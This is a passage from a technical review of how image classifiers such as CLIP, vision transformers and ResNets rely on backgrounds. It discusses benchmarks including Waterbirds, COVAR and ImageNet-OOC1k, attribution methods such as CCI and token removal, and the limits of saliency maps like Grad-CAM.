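OCCAM greatly improved CLIP's accuracy on pictures with artificial backgrounds. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0%. Both figures are far above the 31.5% that Roder and Schweighofer measured for CLIP, probably in part because Rubinstein and colleagues gave it the names of bird species, then sorted its answers into land and water birds. On ImageNet-D, where an image generator places objects in unexpected scenes, accuracy rose from 17.6% to 68.0%. These gains used the correct label to guide the choice of outline. Without it, OCCAM reached 86.8% on Waterbirds and 60.4% on ImageNet-D. CLIP can evidently recognize many of these objects once the distracting scene is removed.

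### Attributing errors to regions

Agarwal and colleagues asked which part of the photograph supported CLIP's wrong answer. Their method, cluster-based concept importance (CCI), works on CLIP's vision transformers in four steps:

1. It groups the patches of the image into clusters with similar features, such as water, sky and bird.
2. It blocks attention to one cluster in every layer, so that the network can't draw on those patches.
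3. It measures how much the similarity between the image and the predicted label falls.
4. It repeats this for each cluster and divides each fall by the sum of all the falls to get the cluster's importance.

Suppose the similarity between a photograph and the label "ship" is 0.30. Blocking attention to the water lowers it to 0.24, to the hull 0.27, and to the sky 0.29. These drops are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, so the water gets 60% of the importance, the hull 30% and the sky 10%. Blocking attention avoids adding the unfamiliar noise or grey fill used in the earlier tests, but it can still miss redundant cues, as greying out single attributes can.

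Agarwal and colleagues classified each error by using IoU to compare the resulting map with foreground and background masks. If the foreground supported the wrong label, they asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether the wrong and correct labels name things that look alike. If so, they counted the error as a fine-grained confusion, such as labelling a jaguar "cheetah".

With this method, they attributed 6.23% of the errors CLIP's ViT-B/16 made on the easy photographs to the background, and 7.26% of those it made on the hard ones. Fine-grained confusions made up 60.4% of errors across the two groups. That figure is higher than the model's error rate on either the easy photographs (32.1%) or the hard ones (46.6%), so these percentages must be shares of errors rather than of all photographs. Background errors therefore occurred on about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, and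 would explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups.

These figures are probably too low, partly because the foreground masks deliberately include other prominent objects. If CLIP labels a photograph based on a bucket next to the animal, the error counts as foreground-driven, although the bucket would count as background in the other benchmarks.

IoU also depends on the size of the masks. Suppose an animal covers 20% of a photograph and the map highlights 10% of the photograph, with 6% on the water and 4% on the animal. Most of the highlighted area is background, but the map's IoU is 4/26, or 0.15, with the animal and 6/84, or 0.07, with the background. If errors are classified by the higher IoU, this one counts as foreground-driven.

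### How both findings can hold

Even if CCI worked perfectly, it might attribute only a few errors to the background when changing the background had caused many of them. In a made-up example, the bear's own pixels give "polar bear" a score of 0.24 and "brown bear" 0.25. Snow adds 0.03 to "polar bear" and nothing to "brown bear", which changes the prediction to "polar bear" even though most of that score comes from the bear.

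| Photograph | "Polar bear" | "Brown bear" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear on snow | 0.27 | 0.25 | Polar bear |
| Bear on grass | 0.24 | 0.25 | Brown bear |

On grass, all the evidence for "brown bear" comes from the bear, so CCI would count the error as a fine-grained confusion. But the same bear on snow would have got the right label. The error occurs because the snow that would have helped is missing, and a map of the grass photograph can't highlight it.

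In such cases, the model's reliance on background shows in its correct answers instead. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a water ouzel (a bird that lives by streams) that CLIP labelled correctly because of the water around it. Their error percentages exclude such cases.

The top-five results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 ranked the correct animal first in 85.4% of easy and 70.3% of hard photographs, and placed it in the top five in 96.1% and 93.2%. The gap shrinks from 15.1 to 2.9 points, and the correct animal is in the top five for most of the hard photographs that the model gets wrong. A small contribution from the background could therefore decide which label comes first, but a difference in pose could too, and these figures don't distinguish between them.

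A more direct test would block attention to the whole background at once in the easy photographs that CLIP classifies correctly, then count how many labels become wrong. This would show how often CLIP depends on the background. Blocking attention to the background in the hard photographs would show how often it misleads CLIP.

### New backgrounds in COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, COVAR, that varies the background of the same photograph. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to put each object into 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a railway track. This produced 33,000 images. They then made 11 altered versions of each one, using changes such as flips, new viewpoints and smaller scales, which brought the total to 396,000.

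The new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

CCI attributed 15.6% of the errors on these images to the background, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. The model got 47.8% of the images wrong, so the errors attributed to the background affected about 7.5% of the images. Even if none of these errors had occurred with the original backgrounds, they would explain less than a third of the 23.8-point drop. The loss of helpful backgrounds could explain some of the rest, as in the polar bear example.

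Damage to the objects could also explain some of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues instructed Emu2 to edit only the background and keep the subject intact, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that every object pixel stays the same. A generative editor can smooth scales or redraw a beak while leaving the animal recognizable to a casual viewer. Such changes would particularly reduce accuracy on classes distinguished by fine detail, and CCI would count the resulting errors as fine-grained confusions.

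Researchers could check for this in two simple ways. They could paste the original object pixels back into the edited pictures and see whether accuracy recovers. They could also have Emu2 redraw each object with its original kind of background, which would measure how much editing alone lowers accuracy, much as Mixed-Same does for pasting in ImageNet-9.

Damage to the objects during redrawing is unlikely to explain all of CLIP's errors. When Agarwal and colleagues combined CLIP's predictions for all the pictures with a given background, the predictions for railway tracks were strongly skewed towards labels such as "bullet train", even when the object was unrelated. Poor redrawing of an object such as a slug would not account for a shift towards train labels.

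Making the objects smaller had a larger effect. The model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the background's share of errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. In these pictures, a mask protected the object while another image generator extended the scene around it, so redrawing is less of a concern.

### SigLIP 2 and later tests

COVAR includes 18 image-text models, among them several versions of SigLIP 2, a 2025 model from Google. SigLIP models also learn from matching images and captions, but their loss scores each possible image-caption pair separately. The table shows results on the pictures with new backgrounds. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the background's share of errors.

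| Model | Accuracy | Background's share of errors | Background errors as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, 256 pixels | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | 64.1% | 19.8% | 7.1% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO, 224 pixels | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |

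The SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 made fewer errors overall than its predecessor, but about the same number that CCI attributes to the background. It also used larger input images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training method. Filtering the training data made less difference here than on CounterAnimal. For ViT-L/14, the background's share of errors was 15.7% when the model was trained on DataComp and 16.9% when it was trained on LAION-2B.

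Research in 2026 has also looked at removing unwanted features after pretraining. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, tested methods for doing this on DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, with CounterAnimal among their datasets. Each method looks for a direction $v$ of length 1 in the model's final features that represents a concept. The researchers then remove that direction from the features $h$ of an image:

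$$\bar{h} = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

If $v$ represented snow and nothing else, a classifier given $\bar{h}$ could no longer use snow, and its accuracy on pictures without snow would stay the same. In practice, the linear method that best separated concepts still caused some harm on images without the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured successful removal only on synthetic pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, because natural photographs don't come in such pairs. Their results therefore don't show how much of the CounterAnimal gap would disappear if a model could no longer use the background.

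DINOv3 is trained without captions but still did much worse on STRANGE-Bench when objects appeared in unusual combinations, so captions can't be the only source of such context effects.

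## Transformers compared with convolutional networks

Most of the newer models in these tests are transformers, while much of the early evidence on backgrounds comes from ResNets. Starting in the first layer, a transformer can combine information from any two patches of the image, which could make it easier for the model to use the background or to ignore it.

On RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues found that transformers tolerated noise better than ResNets overall. Under mild noise, the transformers' relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) was sometimes lower than that of the ResNets, but it rose as the noise grew, while the ResNets' RFS stayed mostly flat.

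This may explain an apparent conflict with Singla and colleagues, who concluded from 42 ImageNet models that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks. They used a single noise level of 0.25, near the low end of RIVAL10's range of 0.12 to 0.82. They also tested nearly 1,000 classes instead of ten, so the noise level may not be the only reason for the difference.

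Moayeri and colleagues found that standard vision transformers (ViTs) with 32-pixel patches had lower RFS on average than those with 16-pixel patches. One possible reason is that a larger patch more often contains both object and background. If a square object is 112 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, its outline crosses about 14% of the 16-pixel patches and 29% of the 32-pixel ones. Background noise would then affect a larger share of the tokens that describe the object.

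DeiTs had much lower RFS than ViTs, although the two share an architecture. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the heavy image alterations in DeiT training made these models more sensitive to backgrounds. But the ViTs had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the alterations from that of the data.

### Do transformers adapt their attention?

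Moayeri and colleagues read the rising RFS as a sign that transformers shift their attention away from a region as it gets noisier. This is plausible, because a transformer computes its attention weights from the contents of the patches, so noisy patches could receive less weight. However, the researchers infer the shift from accuracy and don't measure attention at different noise levels.

RFS can also rise for an arithmetical reason. Suppose a network mislabels 1% of images without noise, and noise on the object always causes three times as many new errors as noise on the background:

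| Noise | New errors, noise on background | New errors, noise on object | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| Moderate | 3% | 9% | 0.43 |
| Strong | 10% | 30% | 0.48 |

The network's relative sensitivity to the two regions stays the same, but its RFS nearly doubles. The 1% of errors the network makes even without noise count under both kinds of noise and pull RFS towards zero, most strongly when noise adds few other errors. A ResNet tolerates noise less well, so it might already be in the "moderate" row at the lowest noise level, in which case its RFS would stay fairly flat.

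A general tolerance of noise could therefore produce the same pattern as adaptive attention. Subtracting each network's ordinary errors before computing RFS would show how much of the rise remains.

### Grey backgrounds

The grey-background test is better evidence for a real difference between the architectures. When Moayeri and colleagues greyed out RIVAL10's backgrounds, adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy. They then trained new linear heads on the grey-background images for twice as many epochs as before, and still only the transformers reached high accuracy.

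The grey probably changed a ResNet's responses at the object's own positions, as Moayeri and colleagues suggest, and probably changed them much less in transformers. If it had only added a fixed pattern to the ResNet's averaged responses, a new head could have learned to ignore that pattern.

Pretraining data probably doesn't explain this result. The test included CLIP models of both architectures, trained on the same captioned images, and DeiTs, trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet.

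Transformers' advantage may not carry over to harder tasks. Bersch and colleagues put cut-out objects from 1,000-class ImageNet on black, white or noise backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points in all six of their representative models, which were four transformers and two convolutional networks (one of them a ResNet-50). None of the six was adversarially trained or trained with SimCLR, so the test left out the kinds of networks that did worst on RIVAL10.

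### Pretraining data can reverse the ranking

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared the two architectures on Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land and water scenes. They fine-tuned ViTs, DeiTs and BiT models, which are a variety of ResNet. Some had pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet (1.3 million images) and others on the larger version (12.8 million by their count). The table gives worst-group accuracy:

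| Pretraining | Transformer, 22 million weights | ResNet, 24 million weights | Transformer, 86 million weights | ResNet, 211 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ImageNet | 85.5% | 75.1% | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| 1,000-class ImageNet | 46.7% | 63.5% | 44.6% | 60.3% |

The smaller transformer beat a ResNet of similar size by 10 points with the larger pretraining set but lost by 17 points with the smaller one. Whether transformers rely less on backgrounds therefore depends on more than architecture. The size of the reversal is less certain, because the transformers in the bottom row are DeiTs, which differ from the ViTs in image alterations as well as data.

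Worst-group accuracy may also exaggerate the difference in background reliance. Ghosal and colleagues placed each bird on both a land and a water scene and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same. The largest ViT was consistent for 93.9% of pairs and the largest ResNet for 92.9%. This gap is one point, compared with nearly nine points for worst-group accuracy in the table.

The difference was much bigger in a test of how well the networks' scores separated bird pictures from land and water scenes with no bird. The area under the curve, where guessing gives 0.5, was 0.91 for the largest ViT and 0.59 for the largest ResNet. Both had been pretrained on the larger ImageNet.

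Ghosal and colleagues attribute the ViTs' advantage to better learning from the few training images in which a bird appears against an atypical background. When they removed 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training set, a ResNet's worst-group accuracy fell to near chance. The accuracy of a ViT of similar size also fell, but less steeply.

They also tested whether long-range attention helps. At test time, they let each patch attend only to patches within a set distance, while the CLS token, which collects information for the final decision, could still attend to all patches. Worst-group accuracy fell steadily as they shortened the distance. At a distance of two patches, the model misclassified every image in the smallest group.

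This shows that the fine-tuned model needed long-range attention, but not that long-range attention makes transformers robust in general. The model had never trained with restricted attention, so the restriction may have damaged its recognition of birds more than its recognition of scenery. Training a transformer with short-range attention from the start would be a fairer test.

### Measuring how far an object is from its background

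ImageNet-OOC1k, which Bersch and colleagues released in November 2026, tests a much wider range of models. It grades how mismatched each scene is, whereas most background benchmarks contrast matching scenes with mismatched ones.

The measure of distance comes from the final layer of ImageNet classifiers. In that layer, each class has a list of weights, and classes with similar weights respond to similar features. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the weights for classes $i$ and $j$, the distance between the classes is

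$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

For example, with only two features, "hen" might have the weights (0.8, 0.6), "goldfinch" (0.6, 0.8) and "holster" (−0.6, 0.8). The distance from hen to goldfinch is then 0.04, and from hen to holster it is 1. Bersch and colleagues compute these distances in ten classifiers (five transformers and five convolutional networks). They put the ten sets of distances on a common scale, average them and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

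Each background keeps the class label of the object that used to be in it. A branch that once held a jacamar, a tropical bird, therefore counts as close to other birds and far from televisions. This measure uses the distance between two object classes as a proxy for the distance between an object and a scene.

To make the images, the researchers removed objects from ImageNet validation photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery and checked each result by eye, which gave 1,137 backgrounds. They also cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes. For the main test, they chose 260 backgrounds and pasted up to four objects of every class onto each, which made 953,862 pictures. They placed the objects in random positions and made them up to half the width and height of the picture.

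### The same decline in both architectures

Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the background's original class in all 35 models (18 transformers and 17 convolutional networks). It was about 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 most distant classes than for the 25 closest, with an average drop of 14.5. This drop excludes the loss from pasting itself, because both groups consist of pasted pictures. CLIP's accuracy also declined. Mismatched backgrounds therefore reduce accuracy in both architectures, though possibly by different amounts.

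There is a risk of circularity, because eight of the tested models also helped define the distance. Bersch and colleagues checked for this by comparing three groups of models:

| Group | Models | Average decline |
|---|---|---|
| Helped define the distance | 8 | 15.4 points |
| Other ResNets and EfficientNets | 6 | 17.2 points |
| Other families | 21 | 13.3 points |

If the decline came from reusing a model's own weights, the first group should have declined the most, but it didn't. The researchers also built new distances from three models pretrained without labels. They had not used these models to define the original distance or included them among the 35 they tested. They froze each model, trained a linear layer on its features and computed distances from that layer's weights. Accuracy still fell, by 8.1 to 12.5 points.

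However, the decline doesn't appear with every reasonable measure of distance. When distance was based on how visually similar photographs of the two classes were, accuracy fell and then recovered, ending about two points higher than it started. Distances in WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's classes, also gave a U-shaped curve. The finding therefore holds for the differences that classifiers use to tell classes apart, not for every sense in which an object can have little to do with a scene.

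### Pasting, difficult objects and unusual backgrounds

Pasting could have caused the decline if distant objects were smaller, rougher or nearer the edge. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 such properties, and none varied much with distance. The most influential, the area of the object's bounding box, accounted for less than 0.4 points of the average decline. Adjusting for sharp changes in colour or brightness at the pasted edge made almost no difference.

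Some objects are harder to recognize than others. When the researchers adjusted for the average difficulty of each cut-out and each background, along with position and size, the average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points but remained in all 35 models. About a third of the original decline may therefore reflect which objects sit at which distances. The researchers also couldn't rule out that particular pairs of cut-out and background look wrong together for other reasons, such as lighting.

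The decline is an average over backgrounds. Across five of the models, accuracy tended to fall with distance on 184 of the 260 backgrounds and to rise on the other 76. The strongest declines were mostly on nature scenes, while rises were more common in settings such as rooms and roads.

Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that a forest suggests a narrower range of objects than a living room does, but they haven't measured which objects people would consider plausible in each scene.

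### When the patches have the answer and the network doesn't

Accuracy alone can't show whether a network failed to detect the object or detected it but predicted another class. To distinguish these cases, Bersch and colleagues examined the patch tokens inside one transformer, ViT-B/16, for 75,000 of the pictures. They applied its final classifier to each of the 196 tokens, which gives a separate class prediction for each patch.

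A misclassified picture counts as "found but lost" if at least 20 patches predict the correct class, and as "no detection" if fewer do. The cut-off is reasonable, since 98.9% of correctly classified pictures had at least 20 such patches.

The network classified 57.2% of the pictures correctly. In another 14.1%, it detected the correct class but did not predict it, and in the remaining 28.7% it did not detect the correct class. When it detected the correct class but predicted another, the correct class usually ranked second, and it was in the top five 98.7% of the time. In the last layer, the patch tokens moved further towards the correct class while the CLS token moved away from it. Bersch and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes fails to combine evidence it already has.

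Most of the accuracy lost as distance grew, though, came from no-detection errors. Found-but-lost errors became only modestly more common.

To see whether the lost answers were recoverable, the researchers wrote a rule that sometimes replaces the network's first choice with its second. It makes the swap if three conditions hold:

1. The two classes have nearly equal scores.
2. In the second-to-last layer, the patches that predict the runner-up are more tightly clustered than those that predict the first choice.
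3. The two classes are far apart on the distance scale, which prevents swaps between lookalikes.

The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others, and it spoiled 456 correct answers. The net gain was 5.7 points.

This shows that intermediate layers held usable information about the object that the final answer didn't reflect. Bersch and colleagues chose the rule's thresholds on the same 75,000 pictures they tested it on, so the result doesn't show how well the rule would work on new ones. They present the rule as a diagnostic, not as a method for practical use.

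With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. These gains are fairer estimates of how well the rule transfers, although they still come from the same images. In the smallest of the four, the rule made more correct answers wrong than it recovered found-but-lost ones, and the net result was positive only because the rule also happened to correct other errors.

One of the four models has no CLS token and averages its patches instead, much as a ResNet averages positions. About 15% of its answers were still found but lost, so the CLS token isn't the cause. ResNets might have the same problem, but nobody has run an equivalent test on them. The analysis doesn't establish what causes the failure, even for ViT-B/16. Finding the cause would require changing how the network combines its patches and checking whether the errors disappear.

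### A background patch can carry the object's class

A patch can predict the object's class without showing the object. The pasted objects cover about 10% of the picture on average, an area equal to about 20 of the 196 patches. Yet in the clearest correct cases, about 142 patches predict the object's class by the end, so most of them must show background.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, studied this spreading directly. For each image, they found the patch whose token was most similar to the network's summary of the whole image (the CLS token in a ViT, or the average response in a ResNet). That patch fell inside the box around the object in 68.4% of images for a ResNet, but only 42.7% for a ViT.

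Another of their experiments suggests that the ViT doesn't rely more on the background. Blanking out the highest-scoring patches in the input image, even when they made up more than half of all patches, didn't reduce the ViT's accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Blanking out the lowest-scoring patches reduced it sharply. The ViT's accuracy therefore didn't depend on the pixels in the high-scoring background patches. The network was apparently using those patches' tokens to store information from the object.

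Shi and colleagues argue that long-range attention makes this possible. When they trained a small ViT with short-range attention in every layer, the best-matching patch fell on the object more often (59.8% of images, up from 50.1%), but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

Some transformers have registers, extra tokens that don't represent a patch and give the network somewhere else to store information about the whole image. Adding registers did not fix the problem in these tests, where the ViT's figure went from 42.7% to 41.5%. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) also warns that registers may not be enough for larger models.

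In *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, Kumar and Jain (2026) measured how far an object's influence reaches in DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels. They gave the network a full photograph, then a crop whose edges followed the patch boundaries. Each patch in the crop kept the same pixels, so its token could change only because the crop removed some of its surroundings or changed its position in the grid.

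In the middle layers, tokens for background 4 to 16 pixels from an object changed 32% to 67% more than tokens for background at least 64 pixels away. But objects in these photographs tend to be near the centre, so the researchers also compared near and far background patches at the same position in the image. In the two models without registers, the difference disappeared. In the two with registers, tokens for nearby background still changed more in the layer they compared, by 8% in one model and 20% in the other.

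The effect mostly faded by the final layer, and some of the nearest patches may have contained a few object pixels. Kumar and Jain didn't test classification, so their result doesn't show whether a classifier uses what the background tokens contain. The result is another reason not to treat a token in a middle or late layer as a record of its own patch.

### Removing one patch at a time

Removing a patch before the network processes the image avoids this difficulty, because attention has not yet mixed the patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* measures spurious reliance this way. It removes each of the 196 tokens in turn and records the drop in the probability of the correct class as that token's influence, $\Delta_k$.

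The study then compares the tokens outside the box around the object with those inside it, using either averages or the single most influential token on each side:

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{average } \Delta_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{average } \Delta_k \text{ inside the box}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest } \Delta_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{largest } \Delta_k \text{ inside the box}}$$

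TSI stands for token spuriosity index. A value above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more than the object. The study applied both versions to three models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture but different training. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the averages were:

| Training | A-TSI | M-TSI |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DINO (matches views of an image, no labels) | 0.33 | 0.35 |
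| MAE (fills in missing parts of an image) | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The supervised model's scores were well over one and a half times as high as DINO's, so training alone can make a large difference within one architecture. This agrees with the Waterbirds results, although those models differed mainly in their data rather than their training method.

The classes with the highest M-TSI included space bar and hockey puck, two of the classes in Hard ImageNet, which suggests that the measure detects real reliance on surroundings. But M-TSI is biased upwards for small objects. If an object fills 16 patches, a large value is more likely to come from the other 180 because there are more of them. Even if every influence were random with an average of zero, the ratio would typically be about 1.5 instead of 1.

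Removing one token at a time can miss redundant cues, as can greying out single attributes. A network could recognize ships by the sea and still have low scores, because when one patch of water is removed, it can use the others.

The study compared its scores with results from the noise test on 4,375 images from Salient ImageNet. The two methods agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more than the object in 60% to 80% of images, depending on the model and the version of the index. This is weaker support than it sounds, because two methods that each independently flagged 20% of images at random would agree on 68%.

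## What saliency maps and single neurons can show

A saliency map is a heat map meant to show which pixels the network's output depended on. The tests described so far involve altering a picture, or removing part of it, and checking whether the output changes. A saliency map needs only the original picture and usually takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Researchers also try to identify what single neurons in the network detect, such as a wheel or a floppy ear.

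### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Moayeri and colleagues used only one saliency method, Grad-CAM, which they chose for its popularity. It works on a late layer of the network, where each filter's responses form a coarse grid (7 by 7 positions in a ResNet-50). Let $A_j(p)$ be the response of filter $j$ at position $p$, $N$ the number of positions and $y$ the score of the chosen class. Grad-CAM takes five steps:

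1. It runs the picture through the network and stores every response.
2. It computes the gradient $\partial y/\partial A_j(p)$, which is how fast the class score would rise if that one response rose slightly.
3. It averages each filter's gradients over all positions, which gives the filter a single weight $\alpha_j$.
4. At each position, it multiplies the responses by the weights, adds them up and replaces a negative total with 0.
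5. It stretches the grid to the size of the picture and rescales the values to between 0 and 1.

Steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_j(p)}, \qquad L(p) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_j \alpha_j A_j(p)\Big)$$

Here is a made-up network with three filters and four positions, for the class "ship":

| Position | Hull filter (weight 1) | Water filter (weight 1) | Wheel filter (weight −1) | Total | Map |
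|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Waterline | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Open sea | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Truck on the quay | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The open sea is highlighted because water raises this network's score for "ship". The truck lowers that score, but the map doesn't show this because step 4 removes negative totals.

As Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, the gradient is the same at every position because a ResNet's class scores depend only on each filter's average response. The averaging in step 3 therefore loses nothing. Before step 4 removes the negative totals, the map divides the class score exactly among the grid positions, apart from a constant. This division is exact for grid positions but not for pixels, because the response at the hull's position draws on a wide area of the picture, which can include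 the sea.

The grid also limits how precisely a map can locate an object. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object must cover about four cells before the map's peak reliably falls inside it. Four cells of a 7-by-7 grid cover 8% of the picture, more than many beaks or ears do. In their brain scans, pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the picture on average, less than one cell of an 8-by-8 grid. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of these scans, about as often as a randomly placed point would.

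### Scoring a map against an object mask

With an object mask, a program can measure how much of a map falls on the object, so nobody has to inspect every map. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). Let $m$ be the mask and $s_\tau$ a yes-or-no version of the map, with a 1 wherever the map's value is at least $\tau = 0.5$. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum m \odot s_\tau}{\sum m + \sum s_\tau - \sum m \odot s_\tau}$$

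The subtraction keeps the overlap from being counted twice. The formula in the RIVAL10 paper's appendix omits it, so a perfect match would score 0.5 instead of 1. This is probably a misprint, because the paper reports average IoUs above 0.5 for some neurons, which the printed formula can't produce.

The study also used four other measures. Suppose a picture has 16 squares and the object covers four of them. The saliency map's values are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 on the object's squares, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 on three background squares, and 0 on the other nine.

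| Measure | What it compares | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | Overlap of the mask and the thresholded map, divided by the area they cover together | 3 / (4 + 4 − 3) = 0.60 |
| Density difference | Average map value on the object, minus the average elsewhere | 0.65 − 0.12 = 0.53 |
| Saliency precision | Share of the map's total value that falls on the object | 2.6 / 4.0 = 0.65 |
| Saliency recall | Share of the object that lies among the brightest squares, which together hold 75% of the total | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |
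| Average precision | How consistently object squares rank above background squares (1 is perfect) | 0.83 |

With the misprinted formula, the IoU would be 3/8, or 0.38.

Object size affects these measures differently. Suppose the bright part of a map covers 25% of the picture. The IoU is 0.40 if that part contains an object covering 10% of the picture, and 0.63 if it lies entirely inside an object covering 40%. A class with small objects can therefore have a low IoU even when the maps are centred on the object. Saliency recall has the opposite bias, because a small object is easier to cover completely.

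The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used several methods to make maps of the same network for 1,401 photographs with boxes marking the objects. "Lift" is the share of the map that falls on the object divided by the share of the picture the object covers, the same ratio as *ForAug*'s foreground focus. "Peak on object" is the share of maps whose brightest point lies inside the box.

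| Method | Lift | Peak on object | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 1.71 | 94.7% | 26.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.53 | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.40 | 88.2% | 42.8% |

The boxes covered 44% of the picture on average, so a diffuse map overlapped them better than a concentrated one. Every map came from the same network, so the differences in overlap don't reflect differences in what the network used.

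### Alignment and noise sensitivity on RIVAL10

Average IoU was similar across the RIVAL10 models, although their noise-based relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) differed widely. The other four measures didn't clearly separate the models either. CLIP transformers consistently scored lower than other models, and standard vision transformers (ViTs) generally scored low too. DeiTs and adversarially trained ResNets had high alignment.

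For some models, the saliency results are nearly the reverse of the noise results. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) of any group, but their saliency maps aligned well with the object. ViTs were more sensitive to noise on the object in every class, but their maps aligned poorly. Moayeri and colleagues concluded that a well-aligned map doesn't always go with high sensitivity to the object.

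The disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong. But for adversarially trained ResNets, at least those trained with $\ell_2$ attacks, the tests with pasted backgrounds support the noise results. These models' well-aligned saliency maps would therefore have been misleading.

Saliency maps may be harder to interpret for transformers. Moayeri and colleagues describe the transformer maps as much patchier than the ResNet maps, which usually had one or two clusters. Background tokens can hold information about the object, so a bright spot on the background may show where the network stored its evidence rather than where in the picture the evidence came from. This could explain why the ViTs have low alignment but high RFS, though nobody has tested it on these models.

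Alignment varied much more between object classes than between models. The class results also depended on the measure. Saliency recall gave birds and ships higher alignment than the other measures did, which the researchers attribute to the smaller masks for birds and ships.

The maps were more useful for finding individual pictures. Moayeri and colleagues sorted the images by density difference. In those at the bottom, networks appeared to use water and coastlines to recognize ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders to recognize birds. This apparent reliance on background agrees with the noise test for these two classes. Some of the pictures were misclassified. The researchers chose the published examples by hand and give no count, so the examples are useful for choosing which cues to test but don't show how often networks rely on them.

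### Why a faithful map can score badly

An object mask shows where the object is, which may not be the part of the image the network used. If a network uses the sea to recognize ships, a faithful saliency map should mark the sea, and so will score badly against a mask of the ship. A misleading map that always marked the ship would score well. Low alignment with the mask can therefore mean that the network used the background or that the map is wrong, and high alignment can mean that the network used the object or that the map is wrong.

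*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about human judgement. Suppose every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, and a network learns to detect the cross. A map that marks the cross is correct, but a person expecting it to mark the tumour would probably call it bad.

In the brain scans, two kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, covered a similar number of grid cells (2.5 and 3.0 on average), but the median lift of SVD-Fusion CAM was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Gliomas have indistinct edges and cause swelling in the surrounding tissue. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use this swelling, which lies outside the tumour mask. They didn't test this by altering the surrounding tissue, so the lift could also be lower because the maps are worse for gliomas.

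### Does the map depend on the network?

A saliency map can mark the object for reasons that have little to do with the network, for example because objects tend to have strong edges. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests. Grad-CAM's maps changed, while those of guided backpropagation, a popular alternative, barely did. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, summarize the result as a warning that saliency methods can produce similar maps even after the weights or labels are randomized.

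Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues repeated the weight test on newer methods. Eigen-CAM's maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the final classifier, and LayerCAM's maps were largely insensitive to its weights. Yet LayerCAM's peak fell inside the tumour in 30.7% of the brain scans, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. A method can therefore locate objects better while revealing less about the classifier's decision.

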